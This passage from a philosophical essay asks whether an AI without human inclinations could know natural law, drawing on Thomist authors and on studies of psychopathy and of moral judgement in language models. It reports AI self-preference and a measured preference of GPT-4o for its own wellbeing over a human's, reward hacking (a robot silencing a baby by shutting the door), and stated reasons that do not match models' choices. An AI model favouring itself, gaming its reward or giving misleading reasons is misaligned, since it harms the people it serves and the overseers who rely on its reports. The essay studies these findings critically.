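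The woman in Hills's example can repeat that eating meat is wrong but can do nothing more with the belief. A language model can usually explain why babies need care and apply the explanation to an adopted child or an elderly parent, so it seems to have the abilities that Hills thinks the woman lacks. If the model lacks something, it may be belief. The woman sincerely accepts what her friend told her, but it is disputed whether a model sincerely accepts anything. Hills could also answer that the model learned its explanations from other people, just as it learned its conclusions, but so did most human beings who can give those explanations.

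McGrath's problem is more serious. People have written manuals on breaking a child's will as well as on comforting him, and writers in some ancient societies accepted that parents could leave an unwanted baby outside to die. A system that learned from all of this would need a way to tell good guidance from bad. The feedback that developers add in later training comes from more people, or from models trained on what people wrote, so it is not an independent check. Maritain might say that human readers have an independent check because they recoil from the idea of leaving a baby to die. This is a real advantage if their inclinations are sound, but slave-owners also recoiled from things, so the reaction alone does not show that an inclination is sound.

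Training on text is only loosely like listening to testimony. A grandmother who tells her son that a feverish baby needs a doctor is vouching for that claim, and he can hold her to it. Much of the text a model learns from, such as novels, jokes and lies, has nobody vouching for its truth. Kim and colleagues add that a statement about what people think or do, such as "Many people find deception to be unethical", is still only a description. They use Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay to show what imitating people can lead to. Tay took up the racist abuse that users sent it until the company shut it down.

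A language model is perhaps more like a stranger who has overheard everyone in a large city for years. He could learn a lot, including what the inhabitants think parents owe their children and which of them usually give sensible advice. Whether he would know that parents ought to care for their children, or only that the inhabitants think so, depends on whether he ever makes the judgement himself.

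The answer may also depend on what sort of thing goodness is. Someone blind from birth can learn from other people that ripe tomatoes are red, though many philosophers think he doesn't know what red looks like. If goodness is like this, the stranger needs to have felt drawn to something in order to be properly acquainted with it. Jensen's comparison with chess suggests that goodness isn't like this, since a person can understand what makes a move an opening without having any feelings about chess.

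### Whether recorded experience could replace one's own

On Grisez and Finnis's theory, people have to see the basic goods for themselves, in experience that their inclinations provide, so testimony would not be enough. But written records contain a great deal of other people's experience. Parents have described sleepless nights, first words, the terror of a high fever and the death of a child. A reader with no inclination to care for children might find enough in such records to see why caring for them is worthwhile.

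Something like this happens to human readers. A man who has never wanted children may read his sister's letters about her children and understand for the first time what she sees in them. But he was once a child, and he has been fond of people and worried about them, so the letters add to experience he already has. A language model has no such earlier experience.

The letters also contain judgements as well as raw material. When the sister writes that the nights were worth it, she has already made the judgement that Finnis thinks each person has to make. If her brother simply believes her, he is relying on testimony. To have the insight himself, he has to see what was good about those nights, perhaps by understanding what the baby gained from them and what his sister gained from the baby. The letters may enable him to see this.

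Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that stops people from caring about babies, and argues that decent people would refuse it whatever the reward. Suppose a mother took it anyway. Finnis could say that, like the historian who has grown bored with history, she still understands the good at stake, her baby's life. Maritain would presumably say that she only remembers a precept she used to know, unless some inclination survives the pill.

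Unlike the mother, who once had the inclination, a language model never did. It is more like someone who was born in the condition the pill produces and has read everything parents ever wrote. Grisez and Finnis do not treat inclinations as premises, so their theory does not require the material for insight to come from the knower's own life. On their view, then, it seems possible for this reader to come to see that caring for a child is good.

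However, Grisez's psychologist could note that she enjoys puzzles without asking what to do with her afternoon. The reader of the parents' letters might also learn everything about why parents value their children and never consider looking after a child as something to do. For Grisez, this would not be practical knowledge. To have practical knowledge, the reader would need to act for purposes of its own, and we can't establish that it does from how many letters it has read.

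### The care of children on each account

The table shows how the main accounts apply to the precept that parents ought to care for their small children. The AI is assumed, for the sake of argument, to be able to understand and reason, which many Thomists deny. Everything in the last column is inference.

| Account | How a mother knows the precept | What a system without human inclinations could have |
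|---|---|---|
| Maritain | Her inclination towards her child guides her judgement | True conclusions about child care, which are not knowledge of natural law in the strict sense |
| Simon | By inclination first, and also by argument if someone has found one | Knowledge by argument, if no premise depends on inclination |
| Grisez and Finnis | She sees in her own experience that the child's life is a good, and reasons from there | The same insight, if written records can replace the experience and it can act for purposes |
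| Jensen | She knows, at least vaguely, what completes human powers | The same knowledge, but no reason to act on it without a suitable will |
| Matchulat | Her inclination directs her attention to the child and makes caring for it look attractive | Knowledge, if something else directs its attention well, or if it follows a philosopher's derivation |
| Brock | Her reason sees the good, and her will then tends towards it | The same knowledge, since inclination comes afterwards |
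| Hou and Green | She can work it out from what human societies need in order to last | Knowledge that human beings must bring up their young |
| Hills | She understands why it is true, or takes someone's word for it | Knowledge on trust, or understanding if it can explain the precept and extend it to new cases |

Only Maritain defines knowledge of natural law in a way that excludes an AI without human inclinations. On most of the other accounts, such an AI could know that human parents ought to care for their children, though it might have no reason to act on that knowledge.

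### Knowing about a law and being under it

An English solicitor can correctly advise a client in Lyon on French inheritance law, even though that law does not govern the solicitor's own estate. A machine might similarly know natural law as a law that applies to others but not to itself.

For Aquinas, natural law binds people because God has promulgated it in their own minds. According to the summary in *The Natural Law*, this happens gradually, as people grow from infancy into the full use of reason. They come under the law's direction as they begin to understand what is good and what they ought to do.

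A guardian angel knows that parents ought to feed their baby, but the precept does not direct the angel to raise young, since it has none. A machine that worked out or read the same precept would seem to be in the same position, knowing what the law requires of parents without being one.

In *Whether natural contingents are subject to the eternal law*, Aquinas also considers the objection that only rational creatures come under the eternal law, because a lawgiver can promulgate a law only to them. He answers that God gives other things an inner principle of action, which does for them what promulgation does for human beings. A dog that nurses her puppies follows the eternal law in this sense, without being told of it. If a language model is not rational, its correct statements about babies are no better evidence that it has received a law than the dog's nursing is.

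If a machine were rational, people could announce a law to it. Aquinas says that those who were absent when a ruler promulgated a law are still bound by it once others have told them, but he is talking about people who were already subject to the ruler. A traveller does not become subject to a foreign statute by hearing about it. Similarly, a machine would not become subject to the natural law just by learning about it from human writings, and would have to be subject to it on some other ground.

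Aquinas traces the precepts about truth and about living with others to reason, so a machine that lived among people might be bound by them because it is rational, without being bound by the precept addressed to parents. It might then owe a baby care for the same reason a hired nurse does. She is not the baby's mother, but she has agreed to look after it, and other people are relying on her.

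## Whether trained or built-in drives could take the place of human inclinations

A hired nurse brings human inclinations to the job, whereas any drives a machine has come from the people who build and train it. Developers routinely give machines goals, and some researchers claim to have measured preferences in language models that nobody deliberately put there. If such drives could take the place of human inclinations, a machine's lack of human nature would matter much less.

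### Natures and artefacts

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes things that exist by nature from things that people make. An animal or a plant has within itself a source of movement and rest. Being a bed gives a thing no such source. If someone drops a bed, it falls because it is made of wood. Aristotle cites Antiphon's remark that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, it would come up as wood and not as a bed.

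Thomists infer that a machine's directedness comes from its makers and users. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees because an engineer arranged its parts to do so, while the metal inside it merely expands and contracts. Tabaczek classifies the goal-directedness of AI as "teleonomy", the biologist Ernst Mayr's preferred term for behaviour directed by a program. Tabaczek holds that teleonomy differs in kind from the directedness of natural things. But Mayr applied the term to organisms, and in a passage Tabaczek quotes, Mayr considers an individual acting on its genetic code no more and no less purposive than a programmed computer. Tabaczek therefore has to base the distinction on Aristotle rather than Mayr.

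The best case against the Thomist inference comes from Aquinas himself. He thinks that God gives every natural thing its inclinations, so an inclination can come from outside a thing and still be its own. In his commentary on the *Physics*, he describes nature as a divine art within things, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to move themselves into the shape of a ship. Training a language model looks a little like this. Nobody writes the rule by which the model answers a worried parent, and after training it answers without its developers' guidance, sometimes in ways they neither wanted nor foresaw. Similarly, breeders selected collies for herding, but when a young collie tries to round up children, the urge is its own.

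A Thomist can reply that the breeder started with a dog, which already had a nature. Aquinas says in the *Summa* that creatures receive their nature from God, and that human beings can only add to the nature a thing already has. In a computer, the things with natures are materials such as silicon and copper, which have no tendency to answer parents. The same chips could run payroll software instead and be no worse as silicon. This is a strong reply on Aristotle's terms, although the carbon in a collie has no tendency to herd either. Aristotelians say that the dog's form makes its matter into one living thing, and that a program does not do this for a computer. Anyone who attributes a nature to a language model has to dispute that claim.

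The origin of a drive seems to matter less than whether its object is good for the thing that has it. In a passage Matchulat quotes, Aquinas argues that an agent would not tend towards an end unless the end suited it, and that what suits a thing is good for it. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm, which is good for the family but not for the thermostat.

### Reward signals

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, a number called the reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. The common description of the reward as what the program wants is usually misleading, because the program will behave as before if developers stop the scoring after training. A dog that sits only for biscuits, by contrast, will probably stop sitting when the biscuits run out. The reward shapes the program more as a breeder's choices shape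 a line of sheepdogs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, similarly warn against confusing a language model's own values with the reward models that developers use to guide its text.

The disposition that training produces is therefore the better candidate for an inclination. Suppose developers reward a household robot whenever its microphone registers that a baby has stopped crying. The robot may learn to feed and rock the baby or to shut the nursery door, since both earn the reward. A trained disposition is only as good as its developers' choice of what to measure. A quiet nursery also does the robot no good, so its disposition is more like the thermostat's than the collie's.

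### Machines that have to keep themselves going

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines to which things could matter. They started from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits it needs to survive. They suggested making robots from soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot could be damaged and would have to act to keep itself within viable limits. Damasio believes that an organism senses through its feelings how well this regulation is going, so he and Man thought these machines might come to have something equivalent to feeling.

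In 2022, with Hartmut Neven, they described something much more modest, a neural network that sorted pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. The pictures it classified could raise or lower its rate of learning, so classifying them correctly was useful to it. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the labels for the pictures kept changing. This shows that vulnerability can help a program to learn. But the program had no body, and its designers decided which pictures would harm it, whereas bread nourishes people whatever anyone decides.

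A full soft robot would be a better candidate. If its battery ran flat or its skin tore, it could no longer do anything, so charging seems good for the robot in a way that a warm room isn't good for a thermostat. The philosopher Philippa Foot, whom Matchulat cites, would disagree. She attributes natural goodness only to living things, because it depends on how an individual relates to the life form of its species, and a robot belongs to no species. Even if a robot that maintains itself counts as close enough to being alive, it would have a counterpart to only one of the inclinations on Aquinas's list, the one towards staying in existence. Keeping within viable limits would not incline it to bring up children or to seek the truth about God.

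### Preferences measured in language models

Mazeika and colleagues report that language models have preferences, and that the preferences of larger models are surprisingly consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference may keep giving the same letter. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked "A" in either order. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000.

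They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the answers. On this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal averages give even odds, and a wide gap between them gives nearly the same choice every time. If a model's answers were a jumble, no set of utilities would predict them well. The predictions improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triads were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

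Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. These rankings stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated or rephrased the questions, or added typing errors.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, also found that rephrasing has little effect on a model's preferences, but the task it is doing has a large effect. They had five models choose among 50 outcomes, either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order held, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange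 one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions in the school essay, in two regions in the video script, and in none in the other settings.

Wording can also affect models' advice about risk. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' advice on high-stakes decisions when the same odds were described as chances of gain or of loss. For conversational questions, the advice differed between the two wordings in 34.32 per cent of comparisons, compared with 7.12 per cent when the same wording was repeated.

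None of this proves that the models have no preferences. People also choose differently when the same odds are described as losses, and a mother may write about her children one way in a school newsletter and another way on an anonymous forum without loving them any less. Trhlik and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether a model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects. The mother's friends can judge her love by how she treats her children. The best check on a model's preferences would be to watch what it does when it can act, and a forced choice between "A" and "B" is a poor substitute.

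In Aquinas's terms, these preferences look more like cognitive appetites than natural ones, since they respond to descriptions of things. A natural appetite shouldn't depend on whether the model is writing a school essay. The broad ordering that held in every setting is a better candidate for a natural appetite, but its stability doesn't show that any of the preferred outcomes would be good for the model.

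### Whose goods the drives would track

Matchulat believes that inclinations help people to know human goods by directing their attention. If he is right, a machine's own drives would direct its attention to whatever satisfied them. A soft robot minding a baby would notice the charging socket before it noticed that the baby was flushed, and might see the baby mainly as a thing whose sharp nails could tear the robot's skin. With enough experience it could form sound general judgements about charging, repairs and keeping dry, but these would concern the good of robots, so having drives is not enough for knowing human good. This is an inference from Matchulat's account, since he doesn't discuss machines.

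Designers could tie the robot's drives to the baby's welfare, perhaps by letting it charge only while the baby was well. The robot would then attend closely to the baby, as a shepherd attends to his sheep. But a shepherd who knows exactly what is good for a lamb may still sell it for slaughter. The robot might likewise learn a great deal about babies, yet it would treat the baby's health as a way of keeping its battery charged.

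Language models sometimes appear to favour themselves. *Utility Engineering* found this in GPT-4o's choices, and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested for it using associations with words such as "love" and "hate". In some versions of the test, the researchers told a model, truly or falsely, which model it was, and it favoured whichever model they had named. This is odd behaviour for an inclination, since a dog called by another dog's name does not start looking after that other dog.

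### Concern copied from human writing

The models may have learned this favouritism from human writing, since people often write about looking after themselves. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences of larger models resemble one another because the models are trained on overlapping text. If models copy self-concern, they may also copy people's concern for children, friends and the sick, and their drives would then point towards human goods.

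However, a father's letters show that he cares about his own child and his own life. A model could copy what he cares about and favour human children, or copy the pattern and favour whatever it counts as its own. GPT-4o's ranking of its own wellbeing looks like a copy of the pattern. But the researchers measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a unit health economists use for human patients, and it's hard to see what a year of healthy life would be for a program.

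A copied concern could still serve some of the functions of an inclination. If a parent sends a chatbot a long message about a broken washing machine and mentions in passing that the baby hasn't had a wet nappy since morning, a good model will address the nappy first, because the baby may be dehydrated. Whatever the cause, the model has picked out the baby's need from the rest of the message, which is much of what Matchulat wants from an inclination. This would not satisfy Maritain, who requires inclinations that belong to the knower's own nature.

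A more serious difficulty is that the model has learned from too many people. Trhlik and colleagues point out that models learn from a mixture of sources with different values, not from one coherent perspective. A woman's inclinations belong to one life, and she has to live with the consequences of following them. A model might reproduce a devoted father's concern in one setting and a cynic's outlook in another. If so, whoever chooses the setting also influences which goods the model attends to. Further training might make the concern steadier, but that would not make the model's judgements accurate.

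### Whether a reliable disposition is enough

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a sufficiently reliable disposition could give a machine a sense of justice even if it felt nothing. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that, in questions of political justice, persons are those with both a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of their own good. In their view, neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have felt experiences.

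Rawls requires citizens to act from the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which seems to exclude a machine that lacks the right inner feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Rawls wanted to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. A committed citizen would keep to them even if her own party became strong enough to ignore them. A machine could be equally dependable, and researchers could test it by placing it in the majority in a simulated vote and then in the minority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think present systems have either capacity, or that future ones will acquire them unless designers set out to provide them.

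A Thomist can accept that a disposition need not be felt, since Aquinas's inclinations need not be felt either. But a machine can be reliable without having a good disposition of its own. One mechanism that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest is internal software that intercepts a system's improper proposals before it acts on them. A married man whose phone blocks every message from a certain colleague may be reliably faithful, but the blocking doesn't make him chaste. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that the software is part of the system, as second thoughts are part of a person. This reply is more plausible if the software also changes what the system proposes next time, rather than only blocking the current proposal.

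Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also consider the objection that a machine's values would not be its own because training had instilled them. They reply that upbringing shapes people's values too, that people can still revise them, and that machines might do the same. This is a good answer on Rawls's terms. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and he accepts that counting grass is this man's good. By similar reasoning, a machine that made the welfare of children one of its final ends would pursue its own good by looking after them, so its good and theirs need not conflict. Aquinas would reject this reasoning. He thinks a thing's nature settles what is good for it, so he would say the man counting grass is missing most of his good.

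The sense of justice that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe also comes later than the inclinations in Maritain's and Matchulat's accounts, because it consists in understanding, applying and acting on principles that human citizens learn as part of their education. A machine could divide food between two children with perfect fairness while relying entirely on what other people had told it for the belief that children ought to eat.

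## Studies of moral judgement in people with impaired feeling and in language models

A machine that accepts on people's word that children ought to eat is roughly like a person who feels no sympathy for children but grew up hearing what adults owe them. Psychologists have tested moral judgement in many people whose guilt and sympathy are weak because of a personality disorder or a brain injury. If these people judge right and wrong as well as anyone else, correct moral judgement doesn't depend on normal feeling. Language models allow a similar test of whether correct moral judgement depends on having a body.

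These studies bear only indirectly on Thomist inclination. A man who feels no pity may still have Aquinas's natural inclination to live in society, because he has it by being human, whether or not he feels it. A Thomist can therefore attribute his good judgements to the unfelt inclination and his bad ones to corrupt habits, as Aquinas did with the Germans. The results matter more to accounts that rely on felt desire, such as the introspective reading of Aquinas, and perhaps to Pope Leo's claim that AI lacks understanding because it lacks an affective perspective. They also matter to Maritain, who wrote that feelings guide the intellect, though he could reply that he meant something deeper than the emotions psychologists measure.

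### Moral and conventional wrongs

Most of the human research concerns psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, lack of guilt and poor impulse control. Researchers have often asked whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Talking in class breaks a convention, and children think it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. They think pulling someone's hair would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three reliably make this distinction.

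James Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, described acts of both kinds to ten psychopathic and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The other patients made the distinction, but the psychopaths on the whole did not. They tended to say that talking in class, like hair-pulling, would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas Blair had expected them to treat both as only breaches of the rules. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair thought that their lack of empathy had kept them from learning why harming people differs from breaking a rule.

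However, men in a secure hospital have an obvious incentive to make a good impression by calling every act seriously wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive by telling 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asking them to pick out that half. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

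*Psychopaths and blame* objects that this version of the task was easier. A prisoner who knows that half the acts are moral wrongs can compare them and choose the worst, whereas Blair's patients had to judge each act separately. It also points out that prisoners who scored high on the emotional component of psychopathy did worse. That component matters most here because it measures a lack of feeling rather than, for example, a criminal record. Together the two experiments leave it uncertain whether psychopaths have trouble with the distinction. Blair's experiment does not show that they cannot make it, because his sample was too small and his patients' motives were too mixed.

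### Dilemmas

Another common method is to ask people about sacrificing one person to save several. In one well-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In a second case, the five will die unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley more readily than pushing the man. One explanation is that the thought of pushing a man to his death arouses a strong emotion. If so, people with weak emotions should be more willing to push him.

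Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave 21 dilemmas of this kind to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. The psychopaths had flatter emotional responses. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly under pressure, but it did in the other two groups. Yet all three groups found direct, personal harm harder to accept than impersonal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about it.

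Fourteen men are too few to rule out a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where personal harm would benefit others, the psychopaths accepted the harm 20 to 40 per cent more often than the other men. This could be chance, but a larger study might have found it significant. The wording of the question is also a problem, because "Would you do it?" is about what the men would choose, not what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* asked 102 students both what they would do and what was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person themselves, but not more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. This is better evidence than Cima's own experiment for the slogan that psychopaths know but don't care, although students with some psychopathic traits are very different from psychopathic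 offenders.

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for social emotions. Antonio Damasio, who later proposed the vulnerable robots, was one of the researchers. The patients had generally normal intelligence but little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, and their skin did not respond normally to disturbing pictures. The researchers compared the patients' answers to 50 scenarios with those of twelve people with other brain injuries and twelve healthy people.

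The patients answered normally when a scenario raised no moral question or involved only impersonal harm. Of the 21 scenarios that involved direct harm, eight were easy, and nearly everyone in the comparison groups agreed on them. All six patients rejected the act in every easy case, including abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. They differed from the comparison groups only on the 13 hard scenarios, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, where their odds of accepting the act were about five times as high.

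People with severely reduced social emotion still knew that parents may not abandon a baby for convenience. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms. On their account, these norms settle the easy cases, but when saving more lives conflicts with not killing, most people also rely on their aversion to killing. This is plausible, but Cima and colleagues ask why weaker embarrassment or guilt should affect only these cases. They suggest that emotion may instead adjust how bad an act seems. The patients would then still judge that smothering a baby to save others is bad, but it would seem less bad to them, so the benefit would outweigh it.

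The patients were also injured as adults. Like the mother who takes Sekatskaya's pill, they had already spent decades with normal feelings, so their judgements may depend on what they learned then. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two adults who had suffered similar damage before the age of sixteen months. Unlike people injured as adults, these two reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. Two cases cannot establish much, but they suggest that people may need feeling more for learning morality than for remembering it. That would matter for a language model, which never had the feelings. But a model learns very differently from an injured child, and may not need feeling to learn the same rules.

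### Why "they know but do not care" is disputed

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement with a total of 4,376 participants. The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

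This is good evidence that psychopaths can tell right from wrong, at least as these tests measure it. But Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of abnormal judgement. A utilitarian, who believes that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, would accept the sacrifice for moral reasons, while a callous person might accept it because he doesn't mind killing. Both would get the same score, so the test cannot show whether either understands what is at stake. *Rational, emotional, or both?* adds that different components of psychopathy are associated with opposite choices in these dilemmas, so a weak overall correlation may hide stronger effects that cancel out.

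Other studies have found differences that dilemmas tend to miss. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how much they cared about several kinds of moral concern. The more psychopathic men cared less about fairness and preventing harm, but about as much as the others about loyalty, authority and purity. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without noticing anyone's distress. It found that psychopathy did affect people's judgements about frightening others, so a psychopathic man may know that it is wrong to break his neighbour's arm but see little wrong in making her afraid to leave her house.

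In Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), psychopathic offenders were more willing than others to excuse accidental harm. Suppose a cook serves a guest nuts without knowing about his allergy, and he dies. Most people know that the cook meant no harm but still find it hard to call what she did permissible, presumably because the death upsets them. The offenders were not obviously wrong, since many philosophers would also call the cook's act permissible. Patients with ventromedial damage, by contrast, tend to judge by results and neglect intentions, according to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*. They might therefore judge a poisoner too leniently if the victim survived, and in that case most people's judgement seems clearly better.

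The slogan also uses "know" in more than one sense. A prisoner may know that society condemns theft without condemning it himself. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is associated with differences both in people's own standards and in their understanding of society's. The difference in people's own standards makes the slogan harder to defend, because a man who sincerely finds cruelty acceptable doesn't simply know that it is wrong and fail to care.

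A Thomist could describe a psychopath who knows right from wrong as an extreme version of Aquinas's unchaste student, who has moral science but lacks the virtue. That would explain how he can answer moral questions correctly and still behave badly, but not Blair's finding that psychopaths seldom mentioned the victim, since a student of ethics should give the right reasons as well as the right answers.

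### How good models' advice is

In written tests, language models do at least as well as most people at giving moral advice and justifying moral judgements. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, showed Americans advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The readers rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. An older model, GPT-3.5, had also justified moral judgements better than a sample of ordinary Americans.

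The readers rated how good the advice seemed, and a confident, sympathetic letter can seem good even when it is wrong. The columnist also had to write for newspaper readers, who want to be entertained. Still, the study makes it hard to claim that only someone with a body can produce advice that people find wise.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, tested models for mistakes that a reader would not notice from a single answer. They gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to several models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. When a dilemma set a moral rule against a better overall result, people leaned towards doing nothing, and the models leaned much further. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", while people were not. For example, if a nurse learns that a colleague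 has been taking painkillers home from the ward, a model may answer "no" both when she asks whether to report him and when she asks whether to keep quiet.

Someone who had a view about the colleague would rarely answer this way. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the bias. The mistake therefore seems to come from the feedback meant to improve the models' answers, and not simply from copying human writing.

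Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the specific biases may be gone. Models are probably still sensitive to wording in general, because *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found this sensitivity in 2026.

### Concepts learned without a body

In *Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how a lack of bodily experience affects a model. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated on the same scales. Some scales were fairly abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others concerned the senses, such as how far people experience a thing by smelling it, or movement, such as how much they use their hands or feet with it.

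The models came closest to people on the abstract ratings, did worse on the sensory ones, and did worst on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. So text alone seems to convey much of what people know about some concepts but less about others, and adding one kind of sensory input helps with the features that depend on it.

The models' success with pleasantness suggests that they can learn from text that people like "holiday" and dislike "funeral". This is surprising if one thinks that only a knower with desires can learn what people find good. But the models have learned about human reactions, as the vet learns about dogs, and this doesn't show that they grasp anything as worth pursuing.

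The precept that parents ought to care for their children involves both sorts of concept. "Ought" and "responsible" are abstract, while "hungry", "feverish" and "exhausted" describe bodily states. These results suggest that a model might explain the duty well but misjudge what it is like to carry out, for example by advising a mother of twins to do something that one person physically can't. Xu's team did not test moral advice, and the models they used are now old. Newer ones learn from images, sound and video as well as text, so they may have narrowed the gap for sensory concepts, though movement is harder to learn about by watching.

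### Competence and correct-looking answers

By 2026 researchers had begun to distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally relevant reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes this distinction from Haas and colleagues, who had described a "facsimile problem" earlier that year. The problem is that the way a language model works doesn't guarantee that the process behind its moral answers resembles the reasoning they appear to express. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests that try to show the reasoning is not genuine.

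*Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports such a test. On standard short cases, which contain little besides the morally important facts, models generally did better than people without training in ethics. The researchers then wrote new cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant detail, and several of the models did worse than people. The standard cases had been easier for the models because they left out most of what didn't matter. This fits Matchulat's view that natural inclinations direct people's attention to human goods. However, a model could also fail because it handles long descriptions badly in general, and people may pick out what matters through habit or upbringing rather than natural inclination.

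Later results are more favourable to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed an earlier evaluation, which used human-written lists of what a good answer to each case should consider. When leading models wrote their own lists for the same cases, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on the human lists. The paper concludes that other researchers had overstated the evidence that models reason badly about morality. This is probably right, but the lists show only that a model can find the relevant points. It might still judge badly, just as someone might list everything a grieving widow needs and still give her foolish advice about selling the house.

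*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the choices that 13 models made with the reasons they gave. It used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which begin with avoiding punishment and self-interest and end with universal principles. Some models justified low-stage choices with high-stage reasons, like a person who keeps a lost wallet and cites respect for human dignity. This mismatch is good evidence that those models' stated reasons did not produce their choices. All 13 models also reasoned at nearly the same level in every dilemma, whereas people vary a lot. That uniformity is weaker evidence, since a person of firm principle might also reason the same way every time.

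People, too, often invent reasons for their judgements afterwards. But Maritain would say that the son who recoils from killing his father bases his judgement on something real, his inclination, even if he explains it badly. If a model's stated reasons are not its real ones, researchers still need to find out what produced its answer. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict is based on what is morally important.

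Some researchers use "competence" in a more demanding sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if the word implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others, present models lack moral competence. By this standard a psychopath lacks it too, however well he distinguishes moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The standard is reasonable for deciding whom to trust with a child, but it combines knowing with caring, and the studies of psychopaths were trying to separate the two.

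### Telling borrowed judgement from knowledge

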